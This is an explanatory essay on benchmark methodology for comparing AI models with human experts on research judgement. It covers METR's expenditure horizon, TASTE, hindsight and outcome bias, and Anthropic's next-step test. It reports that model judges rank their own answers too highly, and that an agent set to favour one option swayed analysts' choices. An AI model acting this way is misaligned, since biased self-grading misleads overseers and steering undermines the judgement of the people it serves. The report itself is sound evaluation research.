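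In RE-Bench, METR's 2024 comparison of AI agents and human experts on AI research engineering, the agents scored higher with short time budgets and the experts scored higher with long ones. Anyone who saw the results for only one of these time budgets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that they find these quickly and then run out. People start more slowly but keep finding new ones. A company that gets a good result from an agent for $1,000 therefore can't expect to double the gain by running it again, because the second run will mostly turn up the same ideas.

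In July 2026, METR defined a measure of the crossover called the expenditure horizon. It is the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much improvement as people would for the same money.

METR estimated the human labour needed to improve results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used a language model to estimate the work behind the other entries. It concluded that a 1 per cent speedup takes about 16 hours of human labour, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500.

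The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could each spend about $10,000, including the cost of experiments. METR then re-tested their results, because random variation in training times can look like progress. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5 per cent, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent, with a horizon of $2,300. METR estimated that people would have achieved about 4 per cent for $10,000. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress.

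These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its estimate of the human effort is probably too low. One contributor said he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which the estimate leaves out. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours the two contributors reported on average for the six improvements METR asked about in detail. Counting this time would raise the estimated cost of the human work and lengthen the agents' horizons.

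RE-Bench showed whether people or agents were ahead after a given time. The newer expenditure horizon compares them by cost, including wages, model use and computing, which makes it more useful to a company deciding whether to spend its next dollar on a researcher or an agent. The new test also starts from code that people had already been improving for two years, so few easy gains remain.

But the human baseline is less controlled. In RE-Bench, experts attempted the same tasks as the agents, whereas for NanoGPT METR had to reconstruct people's effort afterwards. The agents had constant access to 32 powerful chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. The human contributors often worked on a single chip, and the two whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. Using less computing would have made the agents cheaper,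 though METR doubts that it would have changed their horizons much.

The Decoder notes that the test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the dollar figures don't describe the best current agents. The measure also stops working once agents outscore people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. In that case, METR suggests dividing what people must spend to reach a given score by what the agent must spend to reach it. TasteVal uses a similar ratio based on computing time instead of money.

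### Whether baseliners may use AI

If researchers ban AI help, the score gap shows whether a model makes decisions better than unaided people. An employer thinking of handing decisions over to a model needs a baseline set by people who were allowed to use AI, because its staff probably use it already. The gap then shows whether the model alone does better than people with the tools they now use.

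Banning AI tools makes it easier to compare results from different years, since people's unaided skill changes slowly while their tools change every few months. But a ban is hard to enforce when people work from home, and it can also rule out other tools. Nori and colleagues, for example, banned search engines partly because of the AI summaries they display.

If researchers let baseliners use AI, and the baseliners simply accept the choices of the model being tested, the score gap will disappear, however good or bad those choices are. Researchers who allow AI therefore need to record which tools people used and how much they relied on them.

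*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised crossover trial in which 101 American doctors worked under more than one condition in turn. One condition allowed conventional resources but no AI, another provided a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and the third allowed any resource, including AI. The doctors did better in both conditions that allowed AI. Some never used it even when they could, and the difference between users and non-users was larger than the difference between the conditions.

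That larger difference is harder to interpret because the doctors decided for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors use it and average 70 points, while the other 40 average 50. The overall average of 62 is a fair description of a workplace that permits AI. But the doctors who chose to use it may have been more careful to begin with, so requiring everyone to use it might not raise the average to 70.

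Researchers can't work out an AI-assisted baseline from the separate scores of people and models. People would do at least as well with a model as either could alone if they always knew when to rely on it, but METR cites evidence that they sometimes do worse with AI than without it.

Researchers can measure several human baselines in one study. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), each doctor first diagnosed five cases from their own knowledge. The doctors then reassessed the same cases, some with internet resources alone and others with internet resources plus an AI system called RaDaR. This gives separate baselines for unaided doctors, doctors with internet resources, and doctors who also have AI. Without the internet-only group, the researchers could have credited RaDaR with gains that came from looking at a case again or searching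 the web.

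## What counts as the right decision

After the engineers and models in the invented test choose which check to run on each crash, graders need a reference standard to compare each choice with. They can use the actual outcome, expert opinion, or the verdict of a judge who knows how the case ended. A model may score higher than people under one standard and lower under another.

### Outcomes, experts and hindsight

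Graders who score by the actual outcome give a point if the choice worked. For example, an engineer who checks the settings gets the point if the settings were at fault. Any route to success counts, including one no expert would have taken, so this standard can show that a model is better than every person who took the test.

The drawback of judging decisions by their outcomes is that luck affects the score, and only a large number of cases can average it out. Suppose one engineer's choices succeed 60 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent. The weaker engineer will do at least as well as the stronger one in about a third of 20-case tests, but in only about 2 per cent of 200-case tests.

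If graders instead ask experts which check they would have run, the score no longer depends on how the case turned out. Chance still affects it through the choice of experts, since another panel might have preferred another check. A model also loses the mark if it finds a better check than the experts thought of, so it is hard for such a test to show that a model is better than the experts.

A judge with hindsight reads the record of the whole investigation and assesses each choice. If the record shows that a corrupted file caused the crash, the judge can give credit for a plan to inspect the data, even if nobody carried it out. The judge doesn't have to be a better investigator than the people or models being graded, because it is easier to recognise a useful step afterwards than to think of it beforehand. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, language models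 often failed to seek out facts that they could recognise as useful in hindsight. Such a judge could therefore show that a model is better than people. But luck can again affect the grade, because a lucky guess can look like good judgement to a judge who knows the outcome.

### Before or after the result is known

In a prospective test, such as ForecastBench, nobody knows the outcome when the participants choose. In a retrospective test, the outcome already exists and the designers try to hide it from the participants. Retrospective tests are quicker and cheaper because researchers can use old records instead of waiting for results.

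The main danger is that, even if a case was not in the model's training data, its description can give away the answer, because the writer knew which details had turned out to matter. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined this problem in medical benchmarks built from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. Language models did much better at diagnosis when given these summaries than when given a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. Hindsight accounts for at most this difference.

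Hindsight can also affect which cases enter a test. It did in Anthropic's test of next-step decisions, because people can usually tell only later that a researcher had gone off course.

A prospective test can still use expert opinion as its reference standard. Jaffe and Sherburn classify TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, this way because its researchers judged the proposals without knowing how the projects would turn out. Their own benchmark, TasteVal, is also prospective, but it scores the results of experiments that participants choose.

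### How TASTE measures agreement with experts

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each question. The researchers first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

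Each question therefore had two pairs of researchers who had not discussed it with each other. Baig and colleagues could check a researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair, whom they call held-out researchers. On proposals for the same question, the preferences matched this often:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
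| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, two people agreed 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they chose at random. Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion. When only strong-confidence preferences were counted, agreement was 59 per cent before discussion and 68 per cent after, though the 68 per cent comes from only about 60 comparisons.

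To test whether the pairs were simply averaging out their individual errors, Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's original score with the partner's. Agreement was 57 per cent, so the conversation seems to have added something. It may have corrected plain mistakes. In 17 per cent of the 129 disagreements they analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9 per cent one was unaware of earlier work. Other disagreements are harder to resolve through discussion. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

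To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the label, or correct answer. The two proposals could come from different questions, which gave many more pairs, but no proposal could appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The filters removed close calls, so TASTE mostly measures whether a model can pick the proposal that one researcher thought was clearly better, which may be a different skill from choosing between two good proposals.

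### Where the 77 per cent comes from

The human baseline for TASTE is the rate at which held-out researchers agree with the labels. When two proposals came from different questions, often no held-out researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues simulated one. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one.

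Suppose the label favours proposal A over proposal B. The held-out researchers gave A scores of 3 and 2, and gave B scores of 3 and 1. Drawing one score for each proposal gives four equally likely pairs. Two favour A, one favours B, and one is a tie, which doesn't count, so the simulated agreement is two in three.

Human agreement was 77 per cent across the 85 pairs that produced a preference. Baig and colleagues think this is a slight underestimate, because some researchers score more generously than others and combining two people's scores adds noise. Agreement was 83 per cent on pairs that another researcher had scored in full, but there were only 50 of these. The result also depends on the four proposals that appeared most often. Without them, human agreement was about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scored 62 per cent, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 8.

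Fable 5 scored 60 per cent on the full test, the highest of the 19 models in the main comparison, but there were so few pairs that each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The researchers discussed the proposals with a partner before settling on their scores, which the models could not do.

The wording of the task also mattered. In the main comparison, Baig and colleagues told the models to predict a particular researcher's scores. When they asked for the models' own judgement instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60 per cent, but Claude Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62 per cent.

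When Fable 5 could see the research questions, it also did much worse on the 18 pairs from the same question, scoring 31 per cent, than on pairs from different questions, where it scored 69 per cent. Its explanations suggest this was because it often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions said to concentrate on the quality of the research. Part of its gap with the researchers may therefore reflect a failure to apply the marking rules rather than poor research judgement.

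### The agreement ceiling

Baig and colleagues' labels are opinions, and some of them are presumably wrong. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right, which has probability q², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². So:

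agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.77 gives a q of about 0.87. Experts who agree 77 per cent of the time would therefore be right about 87 per cent of the time, because in many of their disagreements only one of them is wrong.

A model that is right with probability p matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

score = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With q at 0.87, a model that scores 60 per cent is right about 64 per cent of the time. The same formula gives the expected scores of better and worse models:

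| How often the model is right | Expected score against the labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 60% |
| 87%, the same as the experts | 77% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 100% | 87% |

Even a perfect model would score only 87 per cent, because it would lose a mark whenever the label was wrong. This limit, called the agreement ceiling, also shrinks score differences near the top. A model that made fewer than half as many mistakes as the experts would lead them by only six points, which would be hard to detect in a test with 92 pairs.

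A model could score above 87 per cent only by predicting the experts' mistakes as well as their sound judgements. That might make it a good substitute for those experts, but the gain above 87 per cent would not be evidence of better research judgement.

TASTE does not meet the assumptions behind this calculation. Each label comes from one researcher with strong confidence, while the held-out researchers could have any level of confidence, so the labels may be more accurate than the held-out researchers' answers. If the labels were right 95 per cent of the time and the held-out researchers 80 per cent, the two would still agree 77 per cent of the time. The ceiling would then be 95 per cent, and a model scoring 60 would be right about 61 per cent of the time.

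The experts' mistakes are probably not independent either. All ten came from a fellowship programme and a research centre in the same small field, and they may share mistaken beliefs. Mistakes they all make don't lower the agreement rate. Suppose they are all wrong about the same 10 per cent of pairs and make independent mistakes on the rest. An agreement rate of 77 per cent would then imply that each is right only about 76 per cent of the time.

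One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so that person's taste strongly influences the scores. Because a proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, one odd opinion of it can produce several bad labels. The assumption that one proposal in a pair is really better may fail when researchers disagree about how much novelty or practicality should count.

Comparisons by held-out researchers provide a limited check on whether Fable 5 is following sound judgement or one person's preferences. Labels that these researchers support are more likely to be right, so a model with some real skill should match them more often. Fable 5 matched 64 per cent of the 63 labels that most held-out comparisons supported, and 56 per cent of the 16 that most comparisons contradicted. The difference is in the expected direction, but 16 labels are too few to tell which Fable 5 is following.

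A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used a language model to compare research reports produced by AI, and recruited people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI to compare some of the same reports. Two experts agreed 58 per cent of the time, while the model agreed with an individual expert 68 per cent of the time. Under the simple formula, the experts would be right 70 per cent of the time and the model about 95 per cent. But the estimate for the model is uncertain, because the margin of error on its 68 per cent agreement runs from 54 to 80 per cent, and under the formula that agreement can't exceed 70 per cent. Some of the agreement may also have arisen because the model and the experts favoured the same superficial features.

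### Predicting which research idea will work

Judging answers by what actually happened avoids the agreement ceiling, but outcomes are expensive to collect if somebody has to run every experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments that other researchers had already published. Each question describes two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules, and the task is to predict which did better on a set of benchmarks. The right answer is the idea that did better on more of them.

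The test is retrospective, so to keep the results hidden, Wen and colleagues removed them from the descriptions and included in each test pair at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. They also compared only ideas from the same paper, since two papers might have used different data or settings.

They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with the right answers attached, and combined it with a tool that searches for related papers. This system was right on 77 per cent of the 1,585 test pairs. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well as chance even with the search tool.

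For the human baseline, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics. The specialists answered 45 questions, which the paper describes as a challenging subset, and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 questions (48.9 per cent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent).

When the human experts score at chance level, any model that scores above chance beats them. Random guessing would get at least 29 of the 45 right about 4 per cent of the time, so this result alone is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the system can do the task. The 77 per cent on the full set is much stronger evidence. It shows that the descriptions contain clues to which idea will win, and that the system has learned to use them.

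It is less clear what the comparison shows about the experts. Wen and colleagues also report a "ceiling human baseline" of 60 per cent, which uses the best expert's score on each topic. They chose those experts by their scores on the same questions, so the best-of-n effect applies. If five people guessed independently on nine questions per topic, the best guesser on each topic would average about 69 per cent. A score of 60 per cent is therefore not evidence that the best experts were skilled.

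The experts agreed with one another somewhat. Individual answers matched the majority vote 75 per cent of the time, but five people tossing coins would reach 69 per cent, because each person's answer counts towards the majority. Nor did agreement make the majority accurate. Wen and colleagues found that people often wrongly expected mathematically complex ideas to win. A shared preference like this can increase agreement while making the answers worse, so expert agreement is not proof of accuracy.

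The experts may also have had too little preparation. The system had learned from thousands of examples with answers, while the experts had only their ordinary experience. Models had a similar advantage over crowdworkers on GLUE. Having the experts first practise on a few hundred pairs and learn the results would give a better idea of what people can do. The existing result supports only the narrower claim that a model trained on past outcomes predicted these outcomes better than specialists who spent nine minutes on each pair.

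Published results are also selective, because papers seldom report ideas that failed outright. Wen and colleagues therefore tried their system on unpublished projects that had taken researchers an average of 103 hours each. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time.

Later work supports the view that training on outcomes matters a great deal. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a similar test from public leaderboards. A small model trained on about 10,600 pairs scored 77.1 per cent. GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent without that training, though it may have far more general knowledge of AI research.

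### Citations as a substitute for success

Some outcomes are hard to observe directly, so researchers use a proxy, which is easier to measure and tends to go with the outcome they care about. TastyBench, released in December 2025, uses the rate at which papers gather citations. For each pair of papers, a model reads descriptions of both and predicts which will do better. The benchmark then compares the ranking produced by these predictions with the papers' actual citation rates. Jaffe and Sherburn class it as retrospective because the papers were already complete.

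Citations are public and can be collected without recruiting experts. They are also some evidence of usefulness, because researchers tend to cite methods they build on. But a paper can receive many citations because its authors are famous, its subject is fashionable, or many people want to criticise it. An excellent paper on a neglected problem may get very few.

If a model predicted citation rates better than people, that would show it could identify what the field pays attention to. Concluding that it was better at choosing research would also require evidence that the papers it favoured were more useful. TastyBench has no human baseline yet, so it can't show whether models predict citations better than people.

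### Judges who know the ending

People find it difficult to ignore the outcome when they assess a decision, a tendency called outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. One of the original experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692.

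Hindsight bias is a related problem. After people learn that something happened, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. In the crash investigation, suppose the evidence pointed strongly to the altered settings but the cause turned out to be corrupted data. The engineer who checked the settings made a sensible decision, but a judge with outcome bias might call it careless because it didn't find the cause, and a judge with hindsight bias might mark it down in the belief that the signs of corrupted data had been obvious all along.

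These biases don't automatically favour people or models. If both are equally likely to guess the true cause, an outcome-biased judge will reward each for lucky guesses about equally often, which makes the gap noisier but doesn't shift it in either direction. The gap does shift if the cases are unusual. For example, in a collection of investigations where the obvious check failed, people or models that favour unlikely explanations will seem to have better judgement than they do.

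Language models may have similar problems as judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a model judge checks only whether the final result is correct and ignores errors in the reasoning. That would be particularly harmful in a test of judgement, where sound reasoning can have an unlucky result.

The evidence on hindsight bias in models is mixed. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely certain outcomes of everyday situations were, then told them what had happened and asked them to estimate again, ignoring the outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates the second time, the opposite of hindsight bias. Sonnet's estimates were about four points higher when it was not told to ignore the outcome. The instructions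 given to a judge can therefore matter, but Jhang asked the models only to estimate probabilities, not to grade decisions.

Test designers can reduce hindsight bias by having the judge mark each choice twice, first with only the information available at the time and then with the full record. If the two marks differ greatly, the designers can check whether the full record revealed a real flaw in the choice or only an unlucky result.

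### When the judge is a model

Many tests use a language model as the judge because it is cheap and can read thousands of answers. If the judge tends to pick answers written by models, the score gap will shift in the models' favour. Suppose an engineer and a model propose equally good checks in 100 cases. A fair judge would pick each of them 50 times. If the model's more familiar style leads the judge to pick its answer in ten of the cases that the engineer should have won, the model will appear to lead by 60 to 40.

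A model judge's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure, because the answer it ranks first may actually be the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a simple comparison of scores does not separate bias from quality, and proposes comparing the judge's scores with trusted judgements of the same answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with the problem by comparing judges with one another. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each model ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank its own model gave it with the average rank from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at nearly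 three places.

Hiding the names didn't prevent this bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed them, it fell slightly, by about 0.09 places. The models were probably responding to style, format or ways of reasoning that resembled their own. Removing the marking criteria also made little difference. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher.

These results compare models with other models. For comparisons with people, Ansari and colleagues cite Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), who found that model judges may prefer AI-written medical answers to human ones, partly because of the AI answers' length and wording. In one of their experiments, long answers still got high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. An engineer who writes "check the debugging flag" could therefore score lower than a model that recommends the same check in three polished paragraphs.

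Putting all answers into the same short format should remove some of this advantage, and using a judge from another developer avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Checking whether the judge is right still requires human experts to mark a sample of the same answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges and specialist doctors compared the same pairs of answers from AI systems. The judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but ranked the others differently. As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings were on average negatively correlated with the doctors' rankings.

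## Testing models at moments where a researcher went wrong

Every case in Anthropic's test of next-step decisions comes from a moment when a researcher made a choice that turned out badly, and the judge is a model with hindsight. *When AI builds itself* published the results in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the article's main concern is that AI systems may soon be able to design, build and train more capable successors on their own. Anthropic considers the test relevant because day-to-day research is largely a chain of next-step decisions, and a model would have to make good ones before it could run an investigation alone.

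### How the test works

Anthropic started with real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A researcher might have been investigating why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic identified a moment when the researcher sent the work off course before it eventually got back on track. This produced 129 moments.

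Anthropic then gave different Claude models the record of the session up to the detour and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had suggested the better step. A model's score is the percentage of moments at which the judge preferred its suggestion to the researcher's.

Suppose an engineer spent three hours checking the settings before she found that a corrupted file had caused the crash. The models would get the error logs and the list of recent changes, but nothing from those three hours. If a model suggested inspecting the data, a judge who knew about the corrupted file would probably prefer that to the engineer's choice. If the model also suggested checking the settings, the judge would have little reason to prefer either. Anthropic hasn't published how the judge handled ties.

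Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 reached 55 per cent, Opus 4.7 59 per cent, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent in April 2026. The test used only 129 moments, so each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Anthropic's chart of the results also has a line for the "practical ceiling". It shows how well a model did when it wrote an "ideal" next step after reading the whole session, including the ending. This is a more realistic upper limit than 100 per cent, because even somebody who knows the ending may not be able to improve on every choice the researcher made.

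The ceiling is probably still too high for a model that doesn't know how things turned out. An answer written with hindsight would go straight to the corrupted file, even if the evidence at the time pointed to the settings. A model with perfect judgement would therefore score below the ceiling in some cases.

### Why detours favour the model

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher could have done better, and it warns that "this isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement". An invented example shows how much this selection can matter.

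Suppose a person and a model face the same 100 decisions. Each chooses well 70 per cent of the time, and whether one chooses well has no bearing on whether the other does. If both choose well or both choose badly, they tie, and a tie counts as half a win. The results would be:

| | Model chooses well | Model chooses badly | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses well (70 decisions) | 49 ties | 21 losses | 35% |
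| Person chooses badly (30 decisions) | 21 wins | 9 ties | 85% |
| All 100 decisions | 21 wins, 49 ties | 21 losses, 9 ties | 50% |

The model and the person are equally good, but a researcher who tested the model only on the person's 30 bad decisions would report that it won 85 per cent of the time. The person would likewise win 85 per cent of the time if tested only on the model's 30 bad decisions.

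A much weaker model could also get a respectable score on the person's bad decisions, because the worst it can do on them is tie. If it chose well only 28 per cent of the time, it would win 28 per cent of them and tie the rest, scoring 64 per cent. On all 100 decisions, it would score 29 per cent.

That result depends heavily on how ties are counted. If ties counted as losses, a score of 64 per cent would mean that the model chose well at 64 per cent of the moments where the person chose badly. Anthropic hasn't published its rule for ties, so the score for Mythos Preview is hard to translate into a rate of good decisions.

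The person and the model also don't always make mistakes independently, because a misleading error log can lead both to choose badly. Suppose the model still chooses well 70 times in 100, but only 15 of those are among the person's 30 bad decisions. It would then win 75 per cent of the time on the bad decisions instead of 85. Shared mistakes reduce the advantage the model gets from this selection, but in this example it remains large.

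Some real detours also came from sensible choices that had unlucky results, so the test favours models that prefer long shots. Because Anthropic used sessions that eventually got back on track, the test leaves out investigations in which the researcher never recovered. Those may include some of the worst human decisions, as well as problems that were too hard for anyone.

The test can still be used to compare models. Every model faced the same researchers' choices at the same moments, so the selection of human mistakes can't by itself explain why Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.5. But that selection makes 50 per cent a poor dividing line between models that are worse than the researchers and models that are better.

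### Combining the detours with the strong moves

Anthropic ran the same test on another 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time in these cases. Anthropic reports this in a footnote as a check on whether the judge was biased, but the result also gives a rough idea of how models might do on a more ordinary mix of decisions.

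Assume that every decision is either a detour or a strong move, and call the share of detours w. If Mythos Preview wins 64 per cent of the detours and 20 per cent of the rest, then:

overall win rate = 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

This passes 50 per cent only when w is more than about 68 per cent. In other words, researchers would have to go off course in more than two out of three decisions before the model came out ahead:

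| Share of decisions that are detours | Model's overall win rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 51% |

Experienced researchers are unlikely to go wrong that often. But the calculation is only an illustration, and it could easily underestimate Mythos Preview, because the 20 per cent figure covers several models and the best of them may have done better. Detours would have to make up 59 per cent of all decisions if Mythos Preview won 30 per cent of the strong moments, and 42 per cent if it won 40 per cent.

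How ties are scored could also matter here. When a researcher has made an excellent move, a model can often do no better than suggest the same one, and a judge has no reason to call that suggestion better. Suppose the model's suggestion is better in 20 of 100 such cases, equally good in 40 and worse in 40. The model would score 20 per cent if ties counted for nothing and 40 per cent if each counted as half a win.

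A more basic problem is that neither set of moments is a random sample. Anthropic picked one set because the researcher's choice had room for improvement and the other because the choice was strong, but many decisions in a working day probably fit neither description. If detours and strong moves each made up 20 per cent of decisions, the model's overall win rate would depend largely on the other 60 per cent. It would be 47 per cent if the model won half of those ordinary decisions, and 53 per cent if it won 60 per cent of them.

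Anthropic could estimate the overall rate directly by picking moments at random, before anyone looked at how they turned out. This would take many more than 129 moments, because at most points in an investigation the next step is obvious and everyone would choose it. To reduce that number, researchers could read each session only up to the chosen moment and mark the decisions that looked difficult. The test could then concentrate on those without favouring either side.

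### The judge and the missing alternatives

The judge was a Claude model, and model judges tend to rank their own answers too highly. It might also favour suggestions from other Claude models because they resemble its own.

The 127 strong moments are Anthropic's best answer to the concern that the judge favours Claude. A judge that nearly always sided with Claude would have done so there too, but this one preferred the models' suggestions only 20 per cent of the time. That is good evidence against an overwhelming bias, but there could still be a moderate one. If an unbiased judge would have preferred the models at 54 per cent of the detours and 10 per cent of the strong moments, a bias that added ten points to each figure would produce the published 64 and 20 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report checking the judge's verdicts against those of experienced researchers.

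Hindsight makes the check harder to interpret. The judge's input shows that the researcher's choice led nowhere at a detour, and it probably also shows when a choice worked at a strong moment. A judge that gave too much weight to results would therefore favour the models at detours and the researchers at strong moments, widening the gap between the two win rates. A stronger bias towards whatever worked might also hide a mild bias towards Claude's style at the strong moments.

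Without hindsight, however, the judge might be no better than the models at working out the next step. Hindsight is also less of a problem when comparing models with each other, because the judge knows the same endings for all of them.

Another difficulty is that the researchers were already working with Claude, so their choices were not purely human. A randomised trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) suggests that this could matter a lot. Fifty professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the experimenters had randomly assigned to favour a particular option. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, the expected rate would be about 50 per cent.

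Some of the 129 detours may therefore have begun with a bad suggestion from Claude. In those cases, a newer model that chose better would be outperforming both an older model and the researcher. This could also help explain why Opus 4.5 scored so close to 50 per cent. Anthropic doesn't say which models the researchers used, but if they used Opus 4.5 or a similar model, its suggestions would often have resembled what they had already decided to do.

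The best defence of comparing models with researchers who use AI is that researchers at the company now work this way. Someone deciding whether to let a model direct an investigation alone needs that comparison, and the test provides it. The test is weaker evidence of how models compare with unaided human judgement. The trial may also exaggerate Claude's influence on the research sessions, because it dealt with a kind of decision that often has several reasonable answers, and a researcher has more reason to reject a suggestion that is plainly wrong.

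The researchers may have known things that were missing from the record, such as a colleague's advice or a plan to reuse the results elsewhere, so what looks like a detour might have been deliberate. The models had an advantage too, because Anthropic stopped the session just before a mistake and asked them what to do next, whereas the researcher had no warning that this decision mattered more than the hundreds around it. Researchers might have avoided some of the detours if someone had prompted them to stop and think.

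Nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge could see what went wrong after the researcher's choice, but had to imagine what the model's alternative would have led to. A plan to inspect the training data looks good to a judge who knows that a file was corrupted, but the inspection might have taken two days or missed the file.

This problem is less serious when the session ended with a clear diagnosis, because the judge can at least check whether the suggestion pointed towards the cause. Anthropic could also restore some sessions to the moment of the detour and let the model continue from there. That would be slower and more expensive, and the outcome would depend on both the model's plan and how well the model carried it out.

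Outside tests of Mythos Preview give some reason to be cautious about its judgement. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the document that Anthropic released with the model, describes tests by METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But the testers, who had very little time, also found that it was weak at judging the quality of ideas and testing hypotheses, and thought it drew overconfident conclusions. These findings are compatible with a rise from 51 to 64 per cent, because a model can get better at suggesting the next step in somebody else's investigation and still be poor at judging which ideas are worth investigating.

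Anthropic does not appear to have published a score on the next-step test for any model after Mythos Preview. Its later proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, recommends measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. The next-step test is not one of the three measurements. A lab could report that AI does most of its research without revealing whether the AI chooses better experiments than people would.

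### Problems that a human panel could not solve

Test designers can also bring human failure into a comparison by sorting the problems after people have attempted them. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions in bioinformatics, the use of software to analyse biological data. One is which human organ a set of cells came from, and another is which gene an experimenter had switched off. Models can install software, download reference data and choose their own methods. Graders mark only the final answer, so the score reflects both a model's choice of method and how well it carries that method out.

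The answers come from facts about the samples, such as which virus a laboratory test had already confirmed in a patient. A question can therefore have a known answer even if no expert can work it out from the data. To show that the data contained enough information, each question writer had to submit an analysis that reached the answer, which is much easier for someone who already knows it.

Up to five experts then attempted each question from scratch. Anthropic called a question "human-solvable" if at least one of them got it right, which was the case for 76. After removing four faulty questions from those that nobody had solved, it called the remaining 23 "human-difficult". Each model attempted every question five times, and its score is the average over those attempts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* gives the scores for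 the strongest and weakest models:

| | 76 human-solvable questions | 23 human-difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel (at least one expert correct) | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% | 5.2% |

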